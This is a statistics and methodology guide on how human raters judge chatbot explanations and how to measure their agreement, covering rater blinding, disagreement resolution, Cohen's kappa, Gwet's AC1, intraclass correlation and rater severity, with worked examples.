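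Similar training can produce very different levels of agreement. Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, describes two panels of six lecturers at one university who used the same rubric to score writing by students with similar backgrounds. Both panels had two training sessions of about two hours and discussed four practice papers. Agreement averaged 0.31 across five qualities of writing in the first panel and 0.75 in the second, on a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement. Members of the second panel recalled that some colleagues had argued forcefully for their practice scores, which led to a useful discussion of the criteria. Szafran thinks this may explain the gap but could not test it. It is safer to measure agreement during training and continue training until agreement is high enough.

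### What each rater sees

Raters need the question, the explanation and the rubric. They should not see the model's name, because a rater who expects good work from a famous model may read its explanations more generously. ETS similarly advises assigning students' responses to raters at random and telling raters as little as possible about the students. Random assignment also keeps a severe rater from marking all of one chatbot's explanations, which would make that chatbot look worse than the others.

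*Quality of marking review of literature on item level marking research* (2014) describes the halo effect, in which an examiner's impression of a student carries over from one answer to the next. Examination boards reduce it by giving a student's answers to different examiners. A rater who recognises a chatbot's style could also carry an impression from one explanation to the next, so it helps to mix explanations from several chatbots.

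Hiding each rater's verdict from the other matters because examiners agree more when the second knows how the first marked, as *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* notes. The first examiner's notes may help the second find the best mark or may simply influence it, and agreement is higher either way. Texas hides the scoring engine's mark from its human scorers for this reason. An evaluator who uses a screening model to oversample should also hide from the raters which explanations it flagged.

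It is harder to decide whether to show raters the answer key. A reference solution saves time and helps them follow an unfamiliar argument, but it may also make errors behind right answers easier to miss, as Yeadon and colleagues noted. One compromise is to have raters record a verdict on the explanation before they see the key and mark the answer. Hiding the key achieves little if raters know that every answer in the sample is correct, so the evaluator should mix in some wrong answers and exclude them when calculating the rate.

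Each rater should get the explanations in a different random order. Meadows and Billington list contrast effects as a source of bias in marking. For example, an average piece of work looks better after a dreadful one. If both raters see the explanations in the same order, contrast effects can lead them to make the same mistakes, which inflates their agreement.

Raters also need an "unclear" option for explanations they can't judge. This is different from the rubric's code for an explanation that is too brief, because the rater may lack the knowledge to judge it. Someone more expert should judge these cases. Dropping them would bias the measured rate of invalid explanations if they are invalid more or less often than the rest.

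### Checking raters as they work

Raters can become stricter, more lenient or more careless over time. Pre-scored responses, like the examination boards' seed scripts, can reveal this if raters do not know which responses are pre-scored. In two examples from ETS, these made up about one in 20 responses for an experienced and stable group of raters, and one in 10 for a group that scored only occasionally. When a rater does badly on them, the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists retraining, rescoring that rater's work and dismissal as possible actions.

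The pre-scored set should contain plenty of correct answers with invalid explanations. If they appeared at their natural rate of 1.6%, a rater who passed everything would score over 98%. The agreed scores need checking too. ETS reviewed any pre-scored response on which fewer than 80% of raters gave the agreed score. It used that threshold for responses scored 0 or 1, the closest match to a verdict of valid or invalid. Sometimes the agreed score was wrong, and sometimes the response was too close to the boundary to be a fair test.

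ETS describes a programme that checked for slow changes in the whole group of raters by mixing 2,000 responses from the previous three years into the current year's scoring. Staff investigated if responses originally scored 2 now averaged above 2.25 or below 1.75. An evaluator can do the same on a smaller scale by having raters judge the same 50 explanations in the first and sixth weeks. If they judge 10 invalid the first time and 18 the second, they have become stricter, and the later ratings are not comparable with the earlier ones.

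### Settling disagreements

Suppose two raters judge 200 explanations. They agree that 20 are invalid and 164 are valid, and they disagree on the other 16. The final rate of invalid explanations could be anywhere from 10% to 18%, depending on how the evaluator settles those 16.

Averaging counts each disputed explanation as half invalid, which gives 14%. It requires no further rating, but it assumes that the stricter rater is right half the time and leaves disputed explanations without a final label.

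A third rater can cast a deciding vote. This works if disagreements come from random slips, but if most raters would miss a particular false step, the one who found it will usually be outvoted. ETS describes a programme that brought in another human when a human and a machine differed by more than one point, then averaged all three scores. ETS's analysis suggested that averaging was more accurate than discarding the outlying score. With only two possible verdicts, though, the average still has to be converted into one of them.

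The raters can also discuss the case. *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* examined 524 scores from a university English placement test. Discussion did not change how severe the raters were overall, but it greatly reduced their bias towards particular students and scoring categories. Ahmadi, in *A Study of Raters’ Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, reports that earlier studies of settling scores by discussion had mixed results, and found discussion useful for training five raters. Discussion suits explanations because a rater can point to the false step, though a confident colleague may win the argument without being right.

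The fourth method is to have an expert settle the disagreement. Texas does this for short answers whenever two human scores differ. For chatbot explanations, the expert can check the alleged error directly, without knowing who alleged it. This is probably the best method when raters have named a false step, though one person then decides the hardest cases, as happened in the physics study.

Johnson and colleagues (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, found that the choice of method for resolving differences between raters' scores may change how many papers pass a high-stakes test. Extra marking does not always help. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports estimates by Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, that using two markers in English would give about one more pupil in 100 the "correct"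 grade, or four more if a third marker were added for large disagreements. In business studies, a second marker on a 16-mark question lowered the chance of a correct grade by about 2 percentage points.

Palermo points out in *The Quest for Consistency* that correcting only the scores that get a second rating also treats students unequally, because a student whose response happens to be read twice has a chance of a better score. A comparison of two chatbots would be unfair in the same way if one had more of its explanations double-rated.

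Whichever method the evaluator uses, they have to compute agreement first, from the two original ratings. In the example above, the raters agreed on 184 of 200 explanations, or 92%. If a third rater settles the other 16 and the evaluator discards the verdict that doesn't match the other two, every explanation is left with two matching verdicts and agreement becomes 100%, as it would even if the original raters had tossed coins.

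Szafran found a university making this mistake with the first of the two panels. When two scores for a piece of writing differed by more than a point, a third rater scored it, and the university usually kept the two closest scores. It then reported reliability coefficients of 0.56 to 0.75, but the coefficients computed from the original scores were 0.09 to 0.47. Szafran put random numbers through the same procedure ten times and got an average coefficient of 0.64, close to the university's average of 0.67.

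### How the Open Proof Corpus did it

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used many of these steps to grade 5,062 mathematical proofs written by six language models. The work took 13 judges four weeks. All of the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Only judges qualified to grade university-level problems received them.

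The problems came from well-known competitions. The researchers wanted about half of the proofs to be correct, so they added harder problems when the models did too well. The final share was 43%. Having plenty of both correct and incorrect proofs is useful for training and testing, but the percentage partly reflects the researchers' choice of problems, so it is not a natural rate.

Each judge saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same irrelevant problem from a 2004 competition in more than 15 solutions, apparently when it was stuck. No other model did this, so a judge who noticed the pattern could have recognised Gemini's proofs even without the name.

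The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in ordinary competition grading. It could contain a small, easily fixed calculation mistake, but it could not leave out a long calculation or assume a pattern without proof. This standard is more lenient about harmless slips than the crossing-out rule, so the two would give different rates for the same proofs. Judges could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

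Before the full grading began, four experienced judges tried the procedure on about 300 proofs. About 35% of these went to two judges, who graded them separately, and the researchers used the disagreements and the judges' questions to rewrite unclear instructions. Over the whole project, the double-graded share was about 10%. It makes sense to double-rate more at the start, when a faulty rule can be changed before it affects thousands of verdicts.

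After several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving judges a summary by a language model, o4-mini, that listed possible problems in each proof without a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. That check would not show whether the summaries made the judges agree more with each other. Two judges who read the same list may find and miss the same errors, so an evaluator who wants independent ratings should leave such summaries out of the double-rated share.

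The judges agreed on 90.4% of the double-graded proofs, and Dekoninck and colleagues infer from this that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. One judge, acting as coordinator, reviewed the disagreements to see whether they came from a misunderstanding, an ambiguous instruction or an error that one judge had overlooked. Most came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

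About nine in ten proofs had only one judge, so if that judge overlooked an error, the flawed proof would have stayed in the data marked as correct. An evaluator with time for more ratings could therefore have a random sample rated twice to measure agreement and use the remaining ratings to recheck explanations that the first rater passed. Overlooked errors are harder to find than wrongly failed explanations, where the rater's stated reason gives someone else a step to check.

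## Computing agreement between two raters

In the following invented example, raters A and B separately judged a chatbot's explanations for 200 of its answers, 150 correct and 50 wrong. Nobody has yet resolved their disagreements.

| Verdict on the explanation | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say valid | 126 | 2 | 128 |
| Both say invalid | 6 | 46 | 52 |
| Only A says valid | 8 | 1 | 9 |
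| Only B says valid | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Both raters passed the explanations for two wrong answers, which someone should recheck if the questions are in mathematics.

Raw agreement is the share of explanations on which the raters gave the same verdict. Over all 200, it is (128 + 52) / 200 = 0.90. A passes 137 of the explanations and B passes 139, so they would often agree even if each had assigned that many passes at random.

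### Cohen's kappa, step by step

Most coefficients that correct for chance have the same form, which Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, gives as

coefficient = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

where po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how far the raters got beyond chance, and the bottom is how far they could have got. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance. For kappa, Cohen defined it in 1960 as the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own overall rate of passes but their verdicts were otherwise unrelated. For all 200 responses, the calculation is as follows.

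1. The observed agreement, po, is 0.90.
2. A passes 137 / 200 = 0.685 of the explanations, and B passes 139 / 200 = 0.695.
3. By chance, both would say "valid" on 0.685 × 0.695 = 0.476 of the responses and "invalid" on 0.315 × 0.305 = 0.096, so pe = 0.572.
4. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.77.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

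On the 150 correct answers alone, raw agreement is 132 / 150 = 0.88, almost as high as before. A passes 134 of these explanations and B passes 136, so chance agreement is 0.893 × 0.907 + 0.107 × 0.093 = 0.820. Kappa is then (0.880 − 0.820) / (1 − 0.820) = 0.33. Chance would produce about 123 matching verdicts, so the raters agreed on about 9 more than chance, out of a possible 27.

Kappa falls from 0.77 over all 200 answers to 0.33 over the 150 correct ones because a rater who sees that an answer is wrong can mark its explanation invalid without finding the faulty step. A and B marked nearly all the explanations for wrong answers invalid, so pooled kappa partly reflects their agreement on which answers were wrong. If their verdicts on the 150 correct answers had been unrelated, but each rater had passed the same number of explanations, kappa over all 200 would still have been about 0.66.

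The evaluator should therefore leave out the wrong answers when computing agreement, just as when calculating the rate of invalid explanations.

### Agreement on each verdict

Kappa combines both verdicts in one number, but the raters may agree well on one and badly on the other. The evaluator can check this with the agreement specific to each verdict:

specific agreement = 2 × (times both gave the verdict) / (times A gave it + times B gave it)

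Agreement on "valid" is 2 × 126 / (134 + 136) = 0.93, and agreement on "invalid" is 2 × 6 / (16 + 14) = 0.40. So if one rater calls an explanation invalid, there is about a 40% chance that the other does too. Of the 150 explanations, 24 were called invalid by at least one rater, and only six by both.

The gap matters because the evaluator is trying to count invalid explanations. Raw agreement of 0.88 comes almost entirely from explanations that both raters passed, many of which were probably easy to judge. The 0.40 is lower because the raters mostly flagged different explanations, even though they flagged nearly the same number, 16 and 14.

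### The kappa paradox

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways kappa can behave unexpectedly. The better known is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if both raters give one verdict much more often than the other, as happened with the 150 correct answers. If the raters had still agreed on 132 of those explanations, but with 66 valid and 66 invalid, and had split their 18 disagreements evenly, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76.

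The second paradox is that kappa can rise when the raters' overall rates of "invalid" verdicts move apart. Suppose A and B still agree on the same 132 explanations, but in all 18 disagreements B says "valid" and A says "invalid". A now flags 24 explanations and B only six, yet kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.36. This happens because chance agreement falls when the raters use the verdicts at different rates, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa.

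The first paradox is common in recent work with language models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 edited texts to see whether each edit had changed the intended feature. One said yes to all 100 and the other said yes to 98, so they agreed on 98%. Kappa was still 0.00, as it always is when one rater gives the same answer every time and the other does not. On another question both raters said yes every time, so kappa was 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

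*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 model raters with reference verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every rater. The best rater had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. The gap seems to come from unbalanced labels, although the paper attributes it to balanced ones. The best rater's figures imply chance agreement of about 0.69, which two raters would reach if each gave the more common verdict about four times in five.

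Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately, as Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) explain in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. This produces two numbers, but many researchers want one, and several statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa.

### The dispute over which coefficient to use

The most popular replacement is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet set out in full in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right verdict or guesses by tossing a fair coin. Agreement can come from chance only when at least one rater guesses, and then it happens half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two verdicts. If m is the average share of explanations that the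 raters pass, the estimate is 4m(1 − m). This is 1 when the verdicts split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Half of it is the chance agreement:

pe = 2m(1 − m)

For the 150 correct answers, m is (134 + 136) / 300 = 0.90, so pe is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18. AC1 is (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.85.

The table compares AC1 with other coefficients for the same verdicts. In the formulas, a and b are the shares of explanations that A and B pass, and m is the average of a and b.

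| Coefficient | Chance agreement, pe | Correct answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Scott's pi | m² + (1 − m)² | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| PABAK | 1/2 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2m(1 − m) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With two verdicts, PABAK ("prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa") is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, Bangdiwala's B, which is a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the squares of the two agreement counts. For the denominator, the evaluator multiplies A's total for each verdict by B's total for the same verdict and adds the two products. For the 150 correct answers, Bangdiwala's B is (126² + 6²) / (134 × 136 + 16 × 14) = 0.86.

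Gwet argues against kappa because it can fall even when the raters are no less accurate. Suppose each rater is right 94% of the time, on valid and invalid explanations alike, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 89% of the explanations, however many are invalid. Under Gwet's equations, kappa is 0.77 if half are invalid but only 0.39 if 5% are. A chapter on *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* adds that Cohen's chance agreement is the probability of agreement only if the raters' verdicts are unrelated, which is not true of competent raters who have read the same text.

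Vach and Gerke (2023) reply in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that unrelated verdicts are a benchmark for comparison, so using them doesn't require believing that the raters actually behaved that way. They also point out that 2m(1 − m) is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same pass rate would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they call counterintuitive.

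AC1 gives odd results when one verdict dominates. Two raters who each pass 90% of explanations at random will agree on 82% of them. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.78. In Vach and Gerke's example, the raters again pass 90% each, but never flag the same case. They agree on 80%, which is the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76.

Gwet also argued that AC1 comes closer than kappa to the "true" reliability when one verdict is rare. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 should be expected to come closer, because Gwet defined the true value using the same coin-tossing model from which AC1 is derived. *From Agreement to Epistemic Alignment* (2026) criticises kappa and similar coefficients more broadly for summarising agreement without modelling how raters reach their judgements.

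If one of the equally good raters in Gwet's example is right 94% of the time and judges 1,000 explanations, 50 of them invalid, the rater flags 47 of the invalid ones but also 57 of the 950 valid ones. More than half of the flags are mistakes. If 500 of the explanations were invalid, the same rater would still flag 500, but only 30 of those flags would be mistakes. Kappa is lower when invalid explanations are rare, partly because an "invalid" verdict is then less dependable. AC1 instead rises from 0.77 to 0.86 as the share of invalid explanations falls from 50% to 5%.

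Kappa is therefore more informative than AC1 for this purpose, though neither replaces agreement on each verdict. AC1 is slightly higher on the correct answers alone (0.85) than on all 200 (0.83), so an evaluator who looked only at AC1 would miss the weak agreement on "invalid" verdicts. The measures used in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) have the same limitation. The paper relies on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1, and omits kappa because most of the examples in its validation sets were expected to get the same verdict. On the 150 correct answers here, those three measures would be 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85, even though the raters agreed on only six of the 24 answers that at least one of them flagged.

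Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it can be low either when raters are careless or when the sample has hardly any invalid explanations. Reporting raw agreement as well helps readers tell these cases apart, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both raw agreement and chance-corrected coefficients. If a sample contains only two or three invalid explanations, no coefficient can show how well the raters recognise them, and the evaluator needs to find more.

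### Scores on a longer scale

On a scale from 0 to 7, scores of 6 and 7 are closer to agreement than scores of 1 and 7. Suppose raters A and B score eight explanations as follows.

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two raters' scores can have a nearly perfect correlation even when the raters find very different rates of invalid explanations. Here, the raters put the explanations in almost the same order, and the correlation between their scores is 0.97. But they give the same score only once, and B's scores are 1.5 points lower on average. If an explanation needed a 6 to count as valid, A would call five of the eight invalid and B would call seven invalid.

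*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Each pair of scores i and j gets a weight, w, between 0 and 1. On this scale, the two usual choices are

linear: w = 1 − |i − j| / 7

quadratic: w = 1 − (i − j)² / 49

A two-point gap has a weight of 0.71 under linear weighting and 0.92 under quadratic weighting. The evaluator multiplies the share of responses with each pair of scores by that pair's weight and adds up the results to get po. Doing the same with the shares expected by chance gives pe, and the formula for kappa stays the same. For the eight explanations, kappa is 0.03 without weights, 0.47 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the scores and report which they used, because the choice can change kappa this much.

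Weighting does not remove the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, raters scored the form of the summaries. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because most scores fell at a single point on the scale.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is useful when there are more than two raters or when some ratings are missing. For numerical scores with no gaps, it is

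alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same explanation) / (average squared difference between any two scores in the data)

In the example, this is 1 − 2.75 / 11.33 = 0.76. For valid and invalid verdicts from two raters, alpha is Scott's pi with the observed agreement, po, adjusted slightly upward to (1 − 1/(2n)) × po + 1/(2n), where n is the number of explanations. On the 150 correct answers, this raises po from 0.333 to 0.336. The calculation leaves out explanations with only one rating, which can be misleading if the missing ratings are "unclear" verdicts, because those explanations are probably harder to judge than the rest.

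The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the explanations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version that treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and leftover error. For n items and k raters, the reliability of a single rater's score is

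ICC = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSR − MSE))

The three quantities come from an analysis of variance and measure how much scores vary between items (MSI), between raters (MSR) and for other reasons (MSE). In the example they are 10.57, 9.00 and 0.29, and the intraclass correlation is 0.79. An evaluator who plans to use the average of the two raters' scores can calculate the reliability of that average with a related formula, which gives 0.88 in the example.

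Some versions of the intraclass correlation ignore any constant difference between raters, and would give 0.95 here. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, show how much this can matter, using invented data in which three judges rate ten counsellors. Each judge scores every counsellor exactly two points higher than the previous judge does. The intraclass correlation is 1.00 if it ignores these differences and 0.18 if it counts them as error. Ignoring them makes sense when only the ranking matters. An evaluator who applies a pass mark should count them, because a rater's severity (a steady tendency to score lower or higher than others) changes the pass rate.

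The intraclass correlation can also be low when exact agreement is high. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had two language models score about 7,900 messages from online policy discussions. On one scale, which rated respect towards the groups a policy would affect from 0 to 2, the models gave the same score to 92.6% of the messages. The intraclass correlation was only 0.29 because scores varied little between messages. In contrast, the models' total scores had a correlation of 0.77 but matched exactly for only 41.8% of the messages.

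The low figure for respect means that the models' scores are poor evidence of which messages were more respectful than others, not that the models often disagreed. The researchers mainly used the total score averaged over whole discussions, which had an intraclass correlation of 0.79, so this weakness affects their main result less than it would affect a study of respect alone.

Pooling items can mislead here, as it did with kappa. Li, Zhao and colleagues had six language models score 150 items from six different tests. The panel's reliability was 0.94 over all the items, but only 0.63 on the open-ended questions and 0.57 on the summaries. Human raters had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.93 on the same two sets. Easy distinctions elsewhere in the pooled items had hidden the models' disagreement, which the researchers call a "reliability illusion".

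### Confidence intervals

A different sample of 150 correct answers would have given a different kappa. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the estimate could vary for this reason. It is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Klein gives a method, due to Gwet, for finding the standard error. Each response makes a contribution to kappa, and kappa is the average of these contributions. When the sample is a small part of all possible responses, the squared standard error is

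V = (sum of squared differences between the contributions and kappa) / (n(n − 1))

For the 150 correct answers, an explanation that both raters passed contributes 0.41, one that both flagged contributes 6.33, and a disagreement contributes about −2.2. The standard error is 0.12, so the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.57. The six explanations that both raters flagged account for about two-thirds of V. Adding a few invalid explanations would therefore help more than adding many valid ones.

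The interval for agreement on "invalid" is just as wide, from about 0.21 to 0.62, because it depends on only 24 explanations, six of which both raters flagged. The interval for kappa over all 200 responses is narrower, from 0.67 to 0.86, but that kappa measures something less useful.

Some software reports a standard error that is valid only for testing whether the raters agree beyond chance. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that this is true of the usual formula for Fleiss's kappa, which extends Scott's pi to more than two raters. The formula assumes no agreement beyond chance, so an evaluator should not use it to build a confidence interval around a kappa of 0.33. Sample size also limits these methods. Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the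 length of the scale, so eight explanations are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to evaluate real raters.

The calculation also assumes that the responses are independent. This is often false for chatbots, because evaluators ask the same question several times. If two raters disagree about whether a shortcut is legitimate, they may disagree on every response that uses it. If the 150 correct answers came from 30 questions, with five to each, the evaluator can resample whole questions rather than individual answers.

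1. Draw 30 questions at random from the 30, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all five responses to each question drawn, along with both raters' verdicts, and compute kappa.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the confidence interval.

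Li, Qian and colleagues similarly resampled whole discussion groups 5,000 times to estimate the standard errors for some of their results, because messages in one conversation influence each other.

With five responses per question, V grows by a factor of 1 + 4r, where r is the correlation between contributions from the same question. If r is 0.25, V doubles, and the interval for kappa widens to run from about 0 to 0.67. If the five responses to each question always behaved alike, the evaluator would effectively have 30 observations instead of 150.

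Resampling questions shows how much kappa might change with other questions, but not with other raters. Gwet's method for including uncertainty from the choice of raters needs at least three raters, so with two, the interval applies only to A and B.

### The Landis and Koch labels

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

| Label | Kappa |
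|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

These labels are conventions. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, though they thought the scale would be a useful guide. Other statisticians have proposed scales with different boundaries. None of these scales accounts for how the ratings will be used, and a kappa high enough for a rough comparison of two chatbots may be too low for deciding whether pupils can use one unsupervised.

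A label also doesn't show the uncertainty in the estimate. The kappa of 0.33 for the 150 correct answers is "fair", but its confidence interval covers parts of "slight", "fair" and "moderate". Klein describes Gwet's more cautious method, which starts at the top of the scale and moves down until there is a 95% probability that kappa falls within the label reached or a higher one. The kappa of 0.33 is only "slight" by that method.

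The labels are especially misleading for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). For the 150 correct answers, switching from kappa to AC1 would change the label from "fair" to "almost perfect" without changing any verdicts. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the labels to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

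### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the table of counts, with correct and wrong answers in separate columns. Readers can use it to calculate any coefficient for valid and invalid verdicts, including those the evaluator didn't choose, and to see how few invalid explanations the results depend on. A short report on the 150 correct answers could give the following.

| What to report | Result |
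|---|---|
| Both valid / both invalid / only A valid / only B valid | 126 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
| Share that each rater called invalid | A 10.7%, B 9.3% |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "valid" | 0.93 |
| Agreement on "invalid" | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa, with 95% confidence interval | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.57) |

The interval in the table is calculated as if the responses were independent. If several responses share a question, the evaluator should instead compute the interval by resampling questions, and report the numbers of questions and responses. If the evaluator picked some explanations because a screening model had flagged them, the report should give separate counts for flagged and unflagged explanations, since oversampling changes the proportion of invalid explanations, which changes kappa.

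For scores on a longer scale, the report should include each rater's average score, the share of exact matches, and either weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation, with the exact version named. It should also state how many explanations the raters marked "unclear" and whether those counted as disagreements.

Agreement on "invalid" is only 0.40, so the evaluator should review the 18 disputed explanations before collecting more ratings. If the raters interpreted the rubric differently, clearer rules may help. If each rater overlooked errors that the other found, the rubric may be fine, but a single rater will miss too many invalid explanations, and both raters may have missed others.

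## Rater severity and the number of raters needed

Two raters may disagree because one is consistently stricter or because each makes separate mistakes, and kappa can be almost the same in both cases. For the 150 correct answers, kappa was 0.33 when rater A flagged some of the 18 disputed answers and rater B flagged the rest, and 0.36 when A flagged all 18.

When each rater is sometimes the stricter one, having more people read each explanation helps, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. When the same rater is stricter in every disagreement, the raters are probably applying different standards, and the evaluator has to decide which is right. An easy first check is to count the disagreements in each direction. If each were equally likely to go either way, all 18 would go the same way only about once in 131,000 times.

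The stricter rater may be the better one. If A flags more explanations because A notices more false steps, an adjustment for severity would cancel correct verdicts. The evaluator can test this by checking whether the steps A named are false.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. In the simplest design, every rater scores every explanation, and the theory treats each score as a sum:

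score = overall average + explanation effect + rater effect + remainder

The explanation effect is how far an explanation is above or below the average, and the rater effect is the rater's severity. The remainder includes slips and one rater's particular view of one explanation. The theory assumes that these effects are unrelated, so the total variance is the sum of their variances.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, estimates the variances from the mean squares used in the intraclass correlation. For n explanations and k raters, the explanations' variance is (MSI − MSE) / k, the raters' is (MSR − MSE) / n, and the remainder's is MSE. For the eight explanations scored from 0 to 7, these variances are 5.14, 1.09 and 0.29, or 79%, 17% and 4% of the total. Differences in severity therefore account for about four times as much variance as the remainder. Adding 1.5 points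 to each of B's scores would remove most of the disagreement.

The evaluator can then predict the reliability of other designs. Suppose a pilot gives variances of 0.50 for explanations, 0.10 for raters and 0.40 for the remainder. With k raters, the two reliabilities are

for ranking: 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40/k)

for absolute scores: 0.50 / (0.50 + (0.10 + 0.40)/k)

| Raters per explanation | Ranking explanations | Absolute scores |
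|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

When the same raters score all the explanations, severity doesn't affect the ranking, because a strict rater lowers every explanation's score by the same amount. But if different raters score different explanations, an explanation can rank low just because it went to a strict rater. An evaluator who wants the rate of invalid explanations needs the right-hand column, because severity changes that rate.

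Severity matters even more for an average over many explanations. With the same variances, the average score of 150 explanations from two raters has a standard error of 0.23. Scoring 1,500 explanations would only lower it to 0.22, because the same two raters' severity would still affect every score. Using four raters for the original 150 would lower it to 0.17. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem in simulations of model raters, where confidence intervals that ignored the choice of rater and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

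The accuracy of these predictions depends on the pilot. A pilot with two raters estimates the variance in severity from the difference between two people, who may be unusually alike or different.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Splitting the variance can understate differences in severity when raters can only mark an explanation valid or invalid. In the variation where A alone flagged all 18 disputed explanations, the raters' share of the variance is 7%. A stricter standard changes the verdict only on explanations near the boundary between valid and invalid, and the calculation counts most of that effect as residual variance.

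The many-facet Rasch model avoids this by placing severity and quality on a common scale. Leaving out most of the subscripts, Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives it as

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = B − D − C − F<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that an explanation gets a score of k rather than k − 1. B is the explanation's quality, D is the criterion's difficulty, C is the rater's severity, and F<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of moving from k − 1 to k.

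With one criterion and two verdicts, D and F can be set to zero. The log odds that a rater passes an explanation are then B − C. An explanation with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of passing with a rater of severity 0, 50% with a rater of severity 1, and 27% with a rater of severity 2.

For two raters, the estimated difference in severity depends only on their disagreements, because the quality of the explanations cancels out. Rater A alone flagged 10 explanations and rater B alone flagged 8, so the estimate is that A is more severe by log(10/8) = 0.22. The standard error is 0.47, so there is no good evidence that either rater is stricter. A 15 to 3 split would have given a difference of 1.6, with a standard error of 0.63.

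The model also helps to find other problems with a rater. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers four besides severity:

- central tendency, where a rater overuses the middle of the scale
- randomness, where a rater's scores are more erratic than the model predicts
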